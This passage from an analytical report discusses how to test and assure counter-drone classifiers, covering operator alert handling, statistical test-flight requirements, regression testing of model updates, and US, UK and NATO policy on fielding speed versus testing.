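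One proposal to avoid overloading operators is to group alerts that arrive close together, limit repeats from the same track, and display alerts with low severity or low confidence unobtrusively. This would help with a roof fan that triggers an alarm every few minutes, but a classifier may also give an unfamiliar drone a low score, and the display would then make its track least visible just when a person should look at it. Tracks labelled "unknown" should therefore be exempt from the rule that makes low-scoring alerts unobtrusive.

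Doroftei and colleagues also want the display to show the system's estimated detection probability and false-alarm rate as conditions change. Operators can count false alarms during a shift but not missed drones, so the detection probability would have to come from earlier tests in similar weather and clutter. The display should indicate when no such tests exist.

The team writes that pointing the camera with a single action and putting the evidence in one place had a "clear, measurable impact", but publishes no measurements. Its advice is plausible and comes from observing real systems, so it is a good basis for a specification, but the buyer still has to measure whether a particular display helps.

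### Requirements for the operator and machine together

The time available to check an alarm before responding is

R / v − t_label − t_response,

where R is the distance at which the radar starts a track, v is the drone's speed, and the other terms are the times needed to label the drone and to respond. At the airbase, this is 3,000 / 15 − 20 − 180 = 0 seconds, so the unit has to start responding before anyone has checked the alarm.

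The operator can still check while the unit prepares. If only the last 20 seconds of the three-minute response are irreversible, the operator has 160 seconds to stop it. That is enough time for a 30-second camera check and a call to ask about friendly drones. This works only if false alarms are rare enough that the unit can start a response to every alarm.

More frequent alerts also leave operators less time for each check. If alerts arrive at random at six an hour, the chance that another arrives during a 30-second check is about 5%. At 60 an hour, it is 39%. Because false alarms come in clusters, the limit on alerts has to apply to every hour, not just to the average.

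The table gives illustrative requirements for the airbase.

| Subject | Requirement for operator and machine | Way to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | At least 60 seconds between the alert and the last moment to stop the response, for 95% of alerts | Time stamps from full exercises |
| Independent evidence | A live camera image within 10 seconds and a current list of friendly flights; a clear warning if either is unavailable | Exercises by day and night, including fog and an unannounced friendly drone |
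| Alert load | No more than six false or "unknown" alerts per operator in any hour | Continuous recording at the site, including bird migration |
| Wrong confirmations | Operators confirm no more than 5% of objects wrongly labelled "drone" | Real classifier errors, replayed or met during exercises |
| Wrong dismissals | Operators dismiss no more than 2% of drones correctly labelled "drone" | Test flights mixed with long periods of ordinary traffic |

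The requirements must limit both kinds of operator error, since a crew that dismissed every alert would never confirm a wrong one. The limit in the last row also affects how accurate the classifier must be. If the classifier labels 95% of drones correctly and operators dismiss 2% of those, the classifier and operators together detect only about 93%. A buyer who needs them to detect 95% together has to require about 97% from the classifier.

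The European Defence Agency annex says that verification and validation can and should include the human operator. Its example is an attack drone, but the advice applies equally to counter-drone sensing. Testers should use soldiers from the units that will operate the system, on shifts of normal length, with their usual radio traffic and other duties. Doroftei and colleagues recommend timing how long operators take to acknowledge an alert, point the camera at the object and reach a verdict.

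The main difficulty is that a good classifier makes few mistakes for operators to catch. To show with 95% confidence that operators meet the 5% limit on wrong confirmations, testers need 59 independent wrong labels and no wrong confirmations. At two false alarms a day, that would take a month. Testers can speed this up by replaying recorded errors through the real display, but if half the alerts in a session are replayed errors, operators will probably become more suspicious than they would be in service. Spreading unannounced replays over many ordinary shifts and several crews would be better. Everyone who could fire a weapon must know that a test is under way, and the weapons must be disabled.

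Testers should also run the same cases with the classifier alone and with operators who see the sensor data but no label. If operators repeat more of the classifier's errors when they can see its label, the label is causing automation bias. The designers could then try showing the camera image first and the label only after the operator has given a verdict. If operators who see the label confirm nearly all of the classifier's false alarms, the buyer shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard in the assurance case.

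## How much testing is enough when drones and software keep changing

If a buyer can't count on operators to catch the classifier's mistakes, testers have to find those mistakes before the classifier enters service. But the drones may change before the tests end. Brigadier General Ross, the head of Task Force 401, told CTC Sentinel that people put the cycle of change in Ukraine at 72 hours or seven days. He added that they mean changes in tactics and radio frequencies, not new technology every week.

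A new control frequency can make a classifier that identifies drones by their radio signals less accurate, but it doesn't change a drone's radar echo. A new airframe can affect both. Many of the weekly changes therefore don't require a new radar model. When a new model is needed, software can reach units quickly. For one small interceptor drone that the task force has tested, Ross said, "all you have to do is load the update".

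### What delay costs

Advocates of early fielding compare a new component with what the unit has now. Suppose the airbase's existing equipment detects 50% of drones and a new, briefly tested classifier detects 80%. With two drones a day, delaying the classifier for another 180 days of testing would let 180 × 2 × 0.3 = 108 more drones pass undetected. Even in peacetime, US installations have one or two drone incursions a day, according to a figure that a supplier attributes to the head of US Northern Command in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026).

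They also argue that approval systems reward caution. An official who approves a faulty system may be blamed for it, but usually nobody records when a drone gets through because an official was slow. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to correct this in a memo of 28 September 2026, which requires approvers to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a corrected version from November, he tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

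Finally, operational use provides data that no test range has, such as data on an opponent's actual drones against the clutter at the site. The Ukrainian acoustic detectors' scores fell in new combat locations, which supports this. Ross wants a force that can identify a new threat and "evolve with it fast enough to keep our warfighters safe".

### What a faulty release costs

Advocates of prior assurance reply that a software fault affects every base that installs it, while a worn part in one radar weakens only one base. If a force installs an update at 100 bases, each facing two drones a day, and the update lowers detection from 95% to 85%, the force will miss 20 more drones a day. An opponent who finds the weakness at one base can also exploit it at all the others.

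Such errors are hard to trace. If the model changes every week while the drones, the weather and the other sensors change too, investigators may be unable to tell which change caused a miss. Operational data also underrepresent misses, because most missed drones leave no record.

How much testing a new classifier needs depends largely on how its labels are used. If it only adds warnings to a screen while the old equipment keeps running, it can do limited harm, mainly by wasting the operator's time, so the argument for early fielding is strong. That argument is much weaker if the labels help to start an engagement, because the first error may bring down a friendly aircraft. It is also weaker if the new classifier replaces the old one, because the unit then loses whatever the old one did well.

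### How many flights a claim needs

If a component detects a share p of drones, the chance that it detects the drone in all of n independent flights is pⁿ. To claim a detection probability of at least p with 95% confidence, testers need pⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

For 90% detection, this is 28.4, so testers need 29 flights. The table also lists the number of flights needed if the plan allows one or two misses.

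| Detection probability to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to fix the permitted number of misses before the first flight. Otherwise, a team whose component misses once in 29 flights can extend the test to 46 flights, and then to 61 after another miss, which raises the chance of passing a bad component above 5%.

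The smallest test, which requires 29 flights without a miss, also fails many good components. A component that detects 95% of drones has only a 23% chance of passing, even though the requirement is 90%. A test of about 180 flights that allows up to 11 misses would pass that component about 80% of the time, and a component below 90% would still have no more than a 5% chance of passing. A supplier whose product is only slightly better than the requirement should prefer the longer test.

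The number of test flights grows quickly when a buyer wants the same assurance in every condition. Five drone types, four weather states and three sites make 60 combinations. At 29 flights each, that is 1,740 flights, or 174 days at ten flights a day. Few components would pass, because even one that detects 99.9% of drones has less than a one-in-five chance of completing all 1,740 flights without a miss.

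A cheaper plan spreads 145 flights evenly over the 60 combinations. Each drone type then gets 29 flights, each weather state about 36 and each site about 48. If the component misses no drones, the buyer can claim at least 90% detection for each type, each weather state and each site, averaged over the other conditions. But each combination gets only two or three flights. If the component detected just half of the fixed-wing drones in rain at one site, it would still detect both drones in two flights there a quarter of the time. Testers can reduce the risk of missing such a weakness by adding flights where they expect trouble, such as small drones in heavy clutter.

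Testing the false alarm rate takes hours of recording rather than flights. If false alarms occur at random at a rate r, the chance of none in a time T is e^(−rT). At a rate of one a day, this chance falls to 5% after 3.0 days, so about 72 hours without a false alarm supports a claim that the system meets a limit of one a day. The airbase's limit of two a day would need 36 hours. Because false alarms come in clusters, a longer recording is safer. Thirty days with no more than 47 false alarms would also support a claim of meeting the airbase's limit, and would cover far more kinds of weather and traffic.

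### Why frames from one flight are not separate trials

A radar that updates every 0.27 seconds produces more than 4,400 results in a 20-minute flight. If all of them were correct and testers treated them as independent trials, one flight would seem to prove a detection probability above 99.9%. But every result comes from the same drone, route, site and weather, so a classifier that recognises the drone at one update will probably recognise it at the next.

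Statisticians describe the similarity of results within a flight by a correlation ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With k flights of m updates each, the number of independent results is roughly

k · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ten flights each produce 1,000 updates, and updates from the same flight have a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 updates carry about as much information as 33 independent results. Longer flights would hardly help, because the limit for ten flights is 10 / 0.3, or about 33.3. The simplest safe rule is to count one result per flight. Results from different flights can also be correlated if the same pilot flies the same drone all morning, so testers should spread flights over different days, pilots and routes.

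### What simulation and earlier evidence can replace

Simulated flights are cheap, but testers first have to check the simulator against real ones. Suppose they fly 100 live flights and simulate the same 100. The component detects the drone in 90 live flights and 95 simulated ones, and the two results differ in seven flights. A much larger simulation of the full range of conditions gives 96%. The best estimate is then 96 − 5 = 91%, with a standard error of

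√((0.07 − 0.05²) / 100) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

The live flights alone would give 3.0 points. Thousands of simulated flights have therefore added about as much information as 33 more live ones. They would add more if the simulator matched the live result on more individual flights, and almost nothing if it matched only the average.

A simulator of this quality is more useful for looking for weak spots. Testers can simulate all 60 combinations, rank them, and fly the real drones in the ones that rank worst. A wrong ranking wastes some flights but doesn't produce a false claim.

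Recordings are more realistic than simulations. If the evaluator stores the radar's raw signals, a new version of the classifier can process years of flights and ordinary traffic overnight. The evaluator should first replay the recordings through the old version and confirm that it reproduces its original labels. Replay only partly works where the classifier steers a sensor, because a new version might have pointed the camera somewhere else. The recordings also lack any drones introduced later.

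Results from other agencies can also count, but for less than local ones. A buyer might treat each flight in another force's trial as half a local flight. Forty flights there without a miss would then replace 20 of the 29 local flights, and testers would fly the other nine at the base. No formula determines the right weight. The buyer has to set it before seeing the results and justify it by showing that the trial used the same version and settings, similar drones and similar clutter. Ross wants to be able to compare a test in Nevada with one in Lithuania, and the task force's common standard should make that possible, but it doesn't remove differences between the sites, such as their birds.

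US test policy has been slow to adopt these methods. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's policies with leading commercial practice. GAO found that the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked early tester involvement, repeated rounds of testing, regular user feedback, and digital twins (computer models of particular real systems). According to a later GAO briefing, the Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five, and rejected one.

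### What a model update invalidates

Retraining changes a network's weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which outputs will change. But a buyer doesn't have to repeat every test.

| Evidence | After the developer retrains the classifier |
|---|---|
| Range at which the radar starts a track | Still valid if the detector and tracker are unchanged |
| Detection, false alarms, calibration and flags for unfamiliar inputs | Invalid until testers have repeated the measurements |
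| Mathematical proof of robustness | Invalid; engineers have to run the tool again |
| Time to label a drone | Needs a check on the service hardware |
| Operators' success in catching errors | Doubtful, because the new version may make different errors |
| Logging and protection against altered files | The mechanisms remain valid; the new version needs its own hash and records |

The quickest check is a regression test, in which the old and new software versions process the same reference recordings. The pass mark has to apply to each drone type, because total detections can rise while detection of one type gets worse. Suppose the old version detects 950 of 1,000 recorded drones and the new one detects 960. The new version may detect 30 drones that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one detected. If all 20 are fixed-wing drones, an airbase that faces fixed-wing attacks should reject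 the update.

Anaudov, Chua and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for counter-drone cameras in *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*. It includes internal reference datasets, a way to grade targets that are hard to detect, and go/no-go criteria for each model. Their paper comes from Resaro, a company that sells such testing. The evaluator should keep part of the reference set sealed and add new flights regularly, so that developers can't gradually fit their models to it.

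For an urgent update against a new type of drone, the airbase could proceed as follows:

1. On the first day, the developer freezes the new version. The evaluator records its hash and runs the regression test overnight.
2. Over the next three days, testers fly the new drone 29 times. Meanwhile, the new version runs in shadow mode, which means that it labels live tracks but operators don't see the labels. Three days also allow a first check on false alarms.
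3. On the fifth day, five bases start to use the new version for warnings only, with the old version still running beside it.
4. If nothing goes wrong in a week, the other bases follow, and the unit decides whether the label may support engagements.

If the system detects the new drone on all 29 flights, that would support a detection rate of at least 90%, but only for the weather on those three days. The staged release limits the damage if the system performs worse in use than in those flights. An update that cut detection by ten percentage points would cause 7 extra misses in a week at five bases, compared with 140 at a hundred. Running the old version alongside the new one should reduce the 7 further.

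Monitoring then has to find what the tests missed. Suppose detection at one base has dropped from 95% to 85%. In a month with 60 drones, the expected number of misses rises from three to nine. A rule that triggers an investigation at seven misses would catch the drop about four times in five and give a false warning in about 3% of normal months. But the rule works only if the base learns of every miss, and it won't. Routine test flights with drones that log their own position are a better source of data. If 20 bases each fly one every working day, the force gets 100 flights a week in which the drone's true position is known.

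The unit should also keep the last approved version ready to load and decide in advance what triggers a return to it, such as more than ten false alarms in a day. However, the old version may not recognise the drone that prompted the update. For that reason, and because opponents adapt, the approval for an urgent update should name the drones and uses it covers and expire on a fixed date.

### The US position on speed and testing

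US policy now strongly favors speed. The Department of War (2026) states in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth has described barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

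He said in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)). This trade-off is reasonable when a failed purchase costs only money. The two risks are hard to separate for a classifier, because a force that buys one with an unknown miss rate has to rely on it in the next attack.

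The counter-drone memo is more cautious than its slogans. It promises approval in days or weeks for systems that have already passed tests and allows interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. It also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to the official release, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Ross also treats testing as necessary. The task force puts its badge on a product in its marketplace only after a test, and if the product falls short, he told CTC Sentinel, suppliers "need to make improvements before we will endorse the product".

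According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". This clause needs a definition because a retrained classifier can have the same product name and hardware and still behave differently. An armed force should therefore treat any change to the weights, the processing or the decision threshold as material until the regression test shows otherwise.

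A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 also helps by linking operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that deliver updates (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*). It requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and main datasets involved (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Keeping the same kind of record for classifiers would make errors much easier to trace.

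The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether new weapons work before they reach the troops, but the office has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times, and the number later rose to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But in early 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid some operational tests.

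Staff also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which matters for radio and radar sensing. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year, while Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". GAO found a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls but no confirmed case of a faulty system in service. This is weak reassurance, because fewer people are looking for such cases.

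Outsiders can also see less of the testing. In August 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon argued that opponents could use AI to identify weaknesses by combining information from unclassified reports, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*. That is a fair reason to withhold a detector's miss rate by drone type, but a poor reason to withhold whether anyone tested the detector.

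The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is under revision. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, plus regression testing of the software after a system is changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. The same memorandum calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across national security, so testing is still formally required despite the push for speed.

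The directive's scope is also uncertain, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A sensor that only gives warnings probably falls outside the directive. But an April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A classifier that feeds such a system would need far more evidence than one whose output is only shown on a screen.

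### Practice in the UK and NATO

Britain and NATO also want to adopt technology quickly. The UK's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 sets a three-month target for signing contracts for rapid commercial purchases, and NATO allies agreed that year to adopt new technology within 24 months. Their AI policies put more weight on assurance than the US strategy does. Both JSP 936 and NATO's principles call for assurance throughout a system's life, though neither specifies how many test flights are needed.

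The procurement deadlines cover the first purchase, but a classifier may change many times after that. A buyer in any of these countries should therefore write the recheck into the original contract, specifying the reference recordings, the number of flights for a new drone type, the pass mark for each type and the number of days allowed. The evaluator can then start on the day an update arrives.
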